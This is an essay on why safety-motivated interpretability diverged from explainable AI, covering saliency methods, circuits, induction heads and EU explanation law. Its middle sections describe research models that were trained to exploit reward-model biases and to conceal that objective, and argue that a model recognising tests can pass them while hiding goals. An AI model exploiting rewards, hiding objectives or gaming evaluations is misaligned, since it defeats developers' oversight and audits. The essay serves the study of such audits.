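# Why safety-motivated interpretability diverged from user-facing explainable AI

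## The two research fields and how they came apart

Explainable AI (XAI) and safety-motivated interpretability are research fields that aim to make neural networks understandable to people. XAI is research on explaining a model's outputs, mostly to users, operators or regulators. Safety-motivated interpretability is research on a model's internals that aims to find or prevent dangerous behaviour in advanced AI. The two fields share some methods and researchers, but they developed mostly separately, and there are competing accounts of why.

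Suppose a bank's model rejects a mortgage application, and the applicant wants to know whether the reason was income, postcode or a missed payment. An explanation of that one decision would answer the question, and the law may require the bank to give one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this legal requirement keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment.

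With a chat assistant, each reply may look fine, and hardly anyone needs to know why it suggested one recipe over another. An outsider who worries about the assistant is asking about the model as a whole, and wants to know whether training has left it with a hidden goal that would shape its behaviour in some untested situation. Amodei notes that asking the assistant is a weak test, because it might be deceptive. A list of the words that most influenced one reply would not answer the question either.

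### Models, and what each method returns

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units, also called neurons. Weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes at one layer for a given input, so they change with the input. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit the examples, so a developer can have every weight on disk and still not know how the model works.

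A classifier is a model that chooses among fixed labels, such as "will repay" and "will default", or "zebra" and "horse". A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. A chat assistant is a language model trained further to hold a conversation.

Saliency methods score how much each part of an input mattered to the output. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of a single input, each with some words or image patches removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The user sees a short list of features with their weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and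 the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can judge whether those reasons make sense.

The same kind of list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on data it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME doesn't use the model's internals, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any classifier. Other saliency methods do run calculations through the network's layers to find how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, but they still produce a map of the input.

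A concept-based method starts from an idea that a person has chosen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the example of stripes and zebras. An analyst runs pictures of striped things and some random pictures through the network, then finds a direction, called a concept activation vector, that separates the two sets in the space of activations. The method returns a single number, the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra". A saliency map would highlight pixels on one animal's flank, and someone would have to look through many pictures and guess that stripes were the reason. The weakness of the concept method is that it can only test concepts somebody has thought of.

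Circuit analysis describes part of a network's algorithm. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often just one neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In one example, a neuron in a middle layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that it responds to windows at the top of the image patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. This is a claim about how the network handles images in general, and researchers can test it by editing the weights and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. However, many of the circuits studied in the paper have fewer than a dozen features, so an accurate description of one is far from enough to predict what the model will do.

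*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces saliency research to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic work to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. The rejected applicant is asking the first question, and the person worried about the assistant is asking something closer to the second. Concept methods are harder to place. Kim and colleagues wanted a tool for people with little or no expertise in machine learning, yet Sharkey and colleagues treat concept-based work as one of the two main approaches within mechanistic interpretability.

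### Chronology

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, and DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, called for proposals for a programme named Explainable AI. The programme began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams built explainable systems for end users and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The plan included both black-box methods, with the work of Ribeiro and colleagues given as the example, and techniques for linking human concepts to units inside a network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth after that.

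Researchers were also studying the internals of models at this time. In April 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues posted *Network Dissection*, a method for labelling the units of an image network. They compared the image regions where a unit was most active with pixel-by-pixel labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, and counted the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough. They also mixed the units of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so single units carried meaning that arbitrary combinations of them mostly lacked. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), lists DARPA's XAI programme among its funders. Kim and colleagues posted their work on concept activation vectors in November 2017 and revised it in June 2018.

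In 2018, Chris Olah, then at Google and later at OpenAI, began trying to understand how neurons work by reading their weights. Olah, who went on to found the rival tradition to XAI, first presented the ideas behind circuits to an XAI audience, in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation for AI explainability. The online journal Distill published the first circuits article on 10 March 2020, and the series ran until April 2021. The plan set out in Distill was to study all 10,000 or so neurons in InceptionV1 one by one, with an open Slack channel to organise the work. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

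Several of the people involved then moved to Anthropic and switched from studying image models to studying language models. In December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applies the approach to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They began with toy transformers that had at most two layers, while GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. They said they hoped to explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of powerful models that did not yet exist.

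Olah and colleagues had found a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers met the same difficulty in larger language models, where most neurons responded to a mixture of things. Anthropic's researchers, and others in parallel, turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Amodei reports that researchers used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

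In 2019, Gunning and Aha listed workshops on explainable AI at conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. Mechanistic interpretability had no dedicated workshop until 27 July 2024, when the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna with 93 accepted papers. In their announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the organisers described it as the first academic workshop on the subject. They later called for papers for workshops at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in 2025 and at ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

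### NLP interpretability, the third group

Explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability differ in motive, but also in their typical models, methods and places of publication. Comparing them with a third group helps to separate these differences. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of computer methods for human language, have analysed the internals of language models since about 2016, mostly without a safety motive. Saphra and Wiegreffe tell their history in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The group's standard tools include the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether the activations reveal, say, the grammar of a sentence. The group has had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and its own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics since 2020.

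NLP interpretability researchers also studied the internals of language models, with methods close to those of safety researchers, but for other reasons. Fear of hidden goals therefore cannot be the only thing that led researchers to the approaches the two groups share, though motive is a more plausible cause of their differences.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools motivate both the NLP and mechanistic communities, and they attribute the concern about catastrophic risk to many researchers on the mechanistic side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe this differently, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe for the statement that AI safety is the common goal of both communities.

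### What "mechanistic" and "diverged" mean

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal steps inside a network that lead from input towards output, as the work on induction heads does. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. This includes probes, which show that some information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, regardless of method, and that community has recently started using saliency methods too. The broad cultural sense covers all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

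"Mechanistic interpretability" here has its broad technical sense, the study of the computations inside a network. This definition doesn't require a safety motive, and it includes network dissection and much of NLP interpretability, whether or not the researchers used the term. "The mechanistic interpretability community" refers to the people who popularised the term, most of whom had a safety motive.

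"Diverged" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to aims or methods. The aims differed in that DARPA wanted to help an analyst or a vehicle operator decide when to rely on a system, while Elhage and colleagues had future models in mind. Whether the methods diverged depends on which ones are compared. LIME and circuit analysis have little in common, but concept activation vectors and a lot of later safety work both look for meaningful directions in activation space.

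The fields can also differ in how they evaluate their work. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability and others wanted user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps people. They argued for a further standard, drawn from natural science, of judging a claim about a network by whether it is true.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most work from the mechanistic interpretability community appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, where many academics never saw it. Researchers who use the same methods can still fail to cite each other, and NLP researchers complained publicly that the mechanistic interpretability community was reinventing their tools. Database counts show this separation but exaggerate it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 works from 2024 under "interpretable machine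 learning" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", but they point out that databases miss the blogs and forums, and that many people do related work without using the label.

Some researchers took part in both fields. David Bau, the first author of *Network Dissection*, gave the opening talk at the 2024 workshop. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the 2017 paper on concept activation vectors and the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as one of several branches of explainable AI, which would make the divergence specialisation within a single field.

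Five explanations for the gap compete, and more than one of them could be true:

- Goals: explainable AI serves people who use a model or live with its decisions, while safety researchers are looking for objectives that a model may conceal.
- Models: explainable AI took shape around classifiers with a fixed set of outputs, and safety-motivated work came to centre on large language models, which called for other methods.
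- Evaluation: the fields accept different kinds of evidence, and each has drifted towards the work that does well by its own standard.
- Venues and networks: researchers trained, published and found funding in separate circles, and so seldom read one another.
- Naming: the fields use much the same methods under different names, and the gap is mostly one of vocabulary.

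## The explanation from goals: informing users or searching for hidden objectives

If the two fields split because their goals differed, the people who paid for or required explanations of a model's outputs should have asked for things that were of little use to safety researchers. Safety researchers should also need something that even an excellent explanation for users would leave out.

### What DARPA asked for

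*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened DARPA's programme, defines the target user as "an end user who depends on decisions, recommendations, or actions" from an AI system. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for further investigation. Because the software raises false alarms and its accuracy can drift over time, the analyst has to decide which items deserve more work. The other example is a test operator who tries out an autonomous system and must decide how to use it on later missions.

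The teams building systems had to pair a more explainable model with an interface that delivered the explanation to the user. The psychology team had to produce a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA ruled out research on related topics, such as modelling the user, unless it helped explain machine-learning models to end users.

Under the resulting test plan, a user would carry out a task using the system's decisions and explanations, and an evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped the user understand and manage it. For comparison, the evaluator would also test existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface. An accurate account of the network's workings would score badly if it didn't make the user better at the task.

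DARPA wanted more than explanations of single decisions. The call ranks the abilities of an explanation system by difficulty, starting with explaining an individual decision. Conveying the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model is harder, and letting the user find and correct its mistakes is hardest, beyond the reach of most techniques of the time. DARPA also hoped that users would gain a sense of how the system would behave in future, which is close to what a safety researcher wants to know. But it described the obstacle as opacity, not deceit. Early AI systems left a trace of their steps and reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, whereas newer systems had learned their own internal representations.

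### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the outcome. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information this required.

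The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. During enforcement, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also included a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

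The Court of Justice took a different view of what would help her. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used, even if the calculation is complicated. The judges suggested that for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. They based this on the main purpose of the right, which is to let people respond to a decision and contest it.

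A short statement of that last kind is easy to produce. A lender could tell a refused applicant that the application would have passed with a slightly higher income. The lender can find this out by changing the income figure and running the model again. Like LIME, this doesn't require looking inside the network.

The suspicion of concealment in this case falls on the company. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain how it had reached the actual result. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. So it matters legally whether an explanation is true, and the safeguard is a human authority with the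 power to demand documents.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the "high-risk" systems the Act lists. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on such a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules, the article doesn't require that the machine decided alone. It applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical impact because the GDPR overshadows it.

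The wording of the law implies that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date under the amended *Article 113*. In July 2026 the European Union published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III, which contains those rules, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out, so it is uncertain how much a person can get from the new right before December 2027.

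These duties fit the explanation from goals well, because a few sentences about one decision can satisfy a regulator, a court or a customer who was refused. But the law cannot have shaped early explainable AI in any detail, since LIME and DARPA's call both date from 2016 and the ruling came nine years later. It more likely sustained demand for methods that researchers had already developed for other reasons. By 2018, EU data-protection authorities were telling companies that they needed simple ways to convey their reasons but did not have to disclose the full algorithm.

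### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Developers normally check a model by deciding what it should do, giving it tasks, and seeing whether it does them. This kind of check can miss a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) compares it to King Lear's test of his daughters. Lear divided his kingdom according to how well they professed their love, and two of them understood the test and flattered him. A model that has learned how its developers grade it could likewise produce the answers they want for reasons they would reject.

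Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one passes every test. If a model with a hidden objective can't recognise tests and fails half of them, one pass lowers the probability to about 5%, and ten independent passes lower it to roughly one in nine thousand. If it can recognise tests and behaves well enough to pass 99% of them, the probability is still 9.9% after one pass and about 9% after ten. The developer has learned almost nothing in this second case, because the model was likely to pass whether or not it had a hidden objective.

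The argument therefore depends on how well a model can tell a test from ordinary use and how consistently it hides its objectives. Testing still has some value, and Amodei grants that one can learn something from how a model answers. He also conceded in 2025 that the evidence for deception and power-seeking came from somewhat artificial experiments, and that some people found the theoretical case "laughably unconvincing". On this view, part of the difficulty is that researchers would struggle to catch a model deceiving or seeking power without a way to see inside it. That reasonably explains why the evidence was thin, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

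A related problem involves no deceit. Tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive, so its objective can match the developers' wishes on every tested input and differ from them on others, even if the model has no representation of being tested. More varied tests help with this problem, but they help against a model that recognises tests only if it fails to recognise some of them.

### An audit with a known answer

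Marks and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, wanted to find out whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. They made a model whose objective they knew so that they could check the investigators' answers.

They built it around a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat assistants. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings of replies, and training then pushes the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes mistakes, the assistant can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

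The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on synthetic documents that described all 52 biases as established facts. The documents imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five. Finally, because the model was quite open about wanting high scores, they trained it never to admit this, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

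The researchers left five biases out of training to test whether the model had an objective or only a set of habits. Learning 47 separate quirks would not lead a model to show the other five. This model exploited them, along with further biases that the researchers first described to it during testing. The only thing connecting chocolate in an omelette with the other behaviours is the belief that reward models rate them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model was doing whatever it had learned would score well.

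Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to identify that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and produce the full list.

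The teams tried a wide range of methods. They talked to the model and listed its odd behaviours, such as including chocolate in a sushi recipe and defending it as adding depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its reply for it with a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

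Three of the four teams succeeded, each after finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases directly or question the model about it. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. With only four teams and several differences in access, this comparison can't establish how much each tool helped, and Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. They also point out that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

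A researcher using sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into features, found the answer fastest, in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. The training documents on which that feature was most active revealed the answer.

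At first the researchers took this as a sign that they had extracted something the model would not disclose. They then tried semantic search, a much simpler tool that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence about concerning behaviours, it found the incriminating documents just as effectively. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so a search engine could match them without using the model.

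Semantic search and feature analysis gave different results for an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. When the researchers used the recipe as a query, semantic search returned more recipes. When they examined the features active while the model wrote it, they found some about reward-model biases among those about cooking. Turning these bias features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, so they were part of the cause. The model's internals therefore showed a link between the recipe and the reward model that was not in the recipe's text. Even so, Marks and colleagues wrote that their work did not yet show whether interpretability adds value to alignment audits in practice.

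### One input, or all of them

The omelette also shows how an audit differs from an explanation for a user. If the model is a function *f* and the user's input is *x*, the user already has *x* and the result *f(x)*, and wants to know which parts of *x* mattered, or which similar input *x′* would have given a different result. A saliency method could report that the word "recipe" in the request led the model to add chocolate to the omelette. That would probably be correct, and it would meet the standard the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested for credit scores, since a request for something other than a recipe would not have produced chocolate. But the request doesn't mention reward models, so scoring its words could not reveal them.

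An auditor has no particular input *x* to start from and must find out whether any input the model might receive would make it behave in a way its developers would not accept. Explaining good replies one by one cannot rule out such an input, although a single bad reply would prove that one exists. The auditor therefore needs to infer a claim about the whole range of inputs from a few observations, such as "this model does whatever it believes reward models favour". That claim covered the five biases that the researchers had left out of training.

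The two cases also differ in whether the model itself might be deceptive. A company might mislead a customer about a credit model that relies on postcodes, but the model would not adjust its calculations to do so. The audited assistant had been trained not to disclose its objective, so its own account of why it added chocolate was weak evidence. Methods that question the model, or observe it in situations that resemble its training, have to account for such training.

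At its strongest, the explanation from goals shows why user-facing explainable AI could accept a short list of factors as a finished answer and safety-motivated interpretability could not. It also shows why concealment became a central concern only in the safety field.

### Whether the goal picks the method

The same auditing game makes it hard to defend the stronger claim that the safety goal required researchers to study the internals of networks. Three teams found the answer by reading the training data, and sparse autoencoders were one way to find the right data. Some purely behavioural methods also worked. The training against disclosure had applied only to the assistant's side of conversations. When the researchers had the model write both sides, it sometimes wrote, as the user, a pointed question about the subject it avoided as the assistant.

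Behavioural tricks may stop working when a model is trained more thoroughly to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They had Claude devise ways to extract a confession, then trained the Llama model to prefer replies that revealed nothing. The confession rate under this sort of questioning then fell to almost zero, which is unsurprising because they tested the model with the same questioning procedure they had used to train it.

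The training against confession did not cover two techniques: the trick with the user's voice, and having the model complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original game, these had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. In the rebuilt model, both worked before the training and essentially failed after it, so the concealment had spread beyond the forms of questioning used in training.

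Sheshadri and colleagues then looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of the 20 most active features responded where the model applied a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film for no reason. It also responded to the synthetic documents about the biases. This is some evidence that a model's internals can reveal what its outputs no longer reveal. It is weaker than the chocolate result, because the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not run an auditing game to test whether anyone would have recognised its meaning. They also did not test whether searching the training documents would have solved the problem, as it had in the original game.

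The safety goal does seem to require evidence that doesn't depend on the model's willingness to disclose. Both activations and training data can provide it. Internals have an advantage when an outside auditor can't see the data, or when no document in the data spells out the problem. A hidden objective that arose from reinforcement learning might leave no such document, but it might also leave no feature as easy to recognise as the one in the game. Marks and colleagues acknowledged in discussion of their work that all their techniques plausibly benefited from training documents that explicitly discussed AI systems with the game's objective.

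The goal of informing users does just as little to determine the method. DARPA was open to both models with a simpler structure and black-box methods, and its programme helped fund the work of Bau and colleagues on the insides of image networks. Other explanation research has served developers who want to debug their own models, and who may have the access and patience to look inside. Safety-motivated interpretability can also be used to provide explanations. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions.

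The order of events is also a problem for this explanation. Olah and colleagues began their work on circuits with InceptionV1, an image classifier that nobody suspected of having hidden objectives, and the auditing game came five years after their first circuits article. Concern about future systems could still have motivated the early work, as Elhage and colleagues said it motivated theirs. But that concern does not explain why researchers started by examining how a network recognises cars, or why their methods changed when they turned to language models.

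## The explanation from models: image classifiers and language models

An obvious possible cause of the split is that the two fields studied different kinds of models. Explainable AI took shape when most researchers were studying classifiers, while safety researchers now work mainly on language models. The researchers who began with circuits in image networks also changed their methods when they turned to language. If the difference in models caused the split, people who study the same kind of model should end up with similar methods whatever their motives, and the fields should have separated at about the time one of them changed models.

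### Attribution needs a score

A saliency method needs a number to explain, and a classifier computes one for every label. Given an image *x*, for example, the network computes a score *S* for "zebra". The simplest gradient method takes the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as pixel *i* changes. The derivatives, one per pixel, form a map the size of the picture, and a person can quickly see whether the bright patch lies on the animal or on the grass behind it.

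A language model computes scores too, but they are scores for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it computes a new set for every token it writes. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

A reply of 300 tokens therefore involves 300 predictions to explain, and the inputs to the later ones include words the model has just written. An analyst could draw a map for each prediction, but many would explain only trivial choices, such as a comma. The analyst could instead attribute the probability of the whole reply, but that probability applies only to one exact wording, and a flattering reply could have been worded in many other ways that were just as flattering. It is also hard to define a score for behaviour that develops over a conversation, as when an assistant slowly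 gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

Text causes problems even where a score exists. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), researchers soon found that tokens' importance scores could change if the input was paraphrased and depended on how the analyst altered the text to test it. An analyst can't make a slight change to a word such as "not" in the way they can slightly darken a pixel.

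The argument applies to open-ended output more than to text as such. LIME produced a useful list of words for the newsgroup posts because that model was a text classifier with only two possible answers. A researcher can also get a single score from a language model by narrowing the question, for example to how likely the model is to finish with answer B.

### When machine learning mostly meant images

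In *Against Monodomainism*, Saphra (2021) used Google Scholar to search the papers from ICML 2020. The search found 541 that cited CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 169 that cited the Association for Computational Linguistics or its sister conferences. MNIST, a small collection of images for testing classifiers, appeared in 264 papers, and two standard text collections appeared in 16 between them. Keyword searches are crude, but these gaps are large. Saphra complained that researchers treated image classification as machine learning proper and language as an application of it.

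This shaped what people understood by "interpretability". Gradient-based saliency was the dominant method for image networks, so according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interpretability meant saliency maps for much of the field. Researchers in natural language processing sometimes borrowed these maps but relied mainly on other tools, which they were using before the circuits researchers arrived.

Olah has recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, Google's AI research group, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". The colleague had been put off by saliency maps, which experiments were casting doubt on at the time. Olah hoped the word "mechanistic" would persuade such sceptics to reconsider interpretability.

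### Circuits in an image classifier

Work on InceptionV1 shows how much circuit analysis already differed from saliency methods. Olah and colleagues examined a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The images they generated to maximize a neuron's activity contained curves. They also drew artificial curves and checked that the neuron responded only near the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

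The circuits researchers then read the weights. Each curve detector receives input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive at points along the curve where the earlier detector's orientation matches the curve's direction, and negative where the orientation is opposite. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to this scheme. Its neurons responded to test curves of various sizes and angles roughly as the original neurons did.

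A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways in neurons that respond to both poses. A saliency map of one photograph might highlight the snout, but it would not show that the network handles the two poses separately.

The circuits work also led to a possible explanation of why some neurons respond to a mixture of things. In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, with little confusion between cars and dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

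### The move to transformers

In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions. Elhage and colleagues argued for studying language models on safety grounds, because people were using them more and more widely and their open-endedness left more room for unexpected and harmful behaviour. The safety goal therefore partly determined the choice of model, so it is awkward to treat the two as rival causes.

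The new models required a different method. The researchers had started from single neurons in InceptionV1. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result. Rotating the space these lists occupy, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual numbers need not mean anything. Transformers also have attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues had little success with the neurons in the remaining layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they studied toy models without those layers.

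An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. At each position it divides its attention among the tokens so far, and it copies information mostly from those with the largest shares. Suppose the text is ABABA. A model with induction heads predicts B, using two heads in different layers. The first head adds a note to each position about the token just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
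|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Note from the first head | none | follows A | follows B | follows A | follows B |

The second head is the induction head proper. At position 5 the current token is A, and the head compares A with the notes. Positions 2 and 4 both hold a B and carry the note "follows A", so they receive most of the attention. The head copies the B to position 5 and raises the probability that B comes next.

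An attention head uses two matrices. The first, *W*_QK, gives positions *i* and *j* the match score *x*ᵢᵀ*W*_QK *x*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The second matrix, *W*_OV, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Because *x*ⱼ includes the information the first head wrote, *W*_QK can match the current A with a position that holds B.

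A one-layer model can't do this, because no earlier head has added the notes. It must rely on fixed associations between tokens, which leads to odd mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay". Induction heads work even on repeated strings of random tokens, where no learned phrase could help. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that this looked more like carrying out an algorithm.

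A gradient-based saliency method can fail on the same circuit. Suppose A has occurred only once before, and the head gives a share *s* = 0.99 of its attention to the B after it. The derivative of a softmax share with respect to its own score is *s*(1 − *s*), which is about 0.01 here but 0.25 when *s* is one half. A slight change in the match would hardly change the head's attention, so the method gives the earlier A little credit, although the head needed it to find the B. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as a test case for gradient methods. LIME would probably detect that the earlier A matters, since it deletes words, and deleting that A would destroy the match. But LIME would show only that certain words mattered in this text, while the circuit describes what happens for any A and B.

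It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 tests in which the researchers disabled an attention head. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this improvement appeared during a short period early in training, as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

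Olsson and colleagues considered the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but for large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement was mainly correlational. The researchers had rebuilt the curve circuit by hand but had nothing comparable for a large language model.

### Explainable AI turns to language models

Explainable AI also extended to language models. In *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed these models from what they called an explainability perspective. They named mechanistic interpretability as their main technique for studying how knowledge is built into a model's components, and they explained superposition, transformer circuits and induction heads. They wanted to understand the models for reasons that included user trust, false statements and misalignment with human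 values. As the explanation from models predicts, researchers with mixed motives adopted methods that others had developed for the same kind of network.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, covers feature attribution, probing, attention-based methods and chain-of-thought prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which no image classifier could do. Written reasoning suits the original aims of explainable AI well because anyone can read it without access to the network. Its value as an explanation depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

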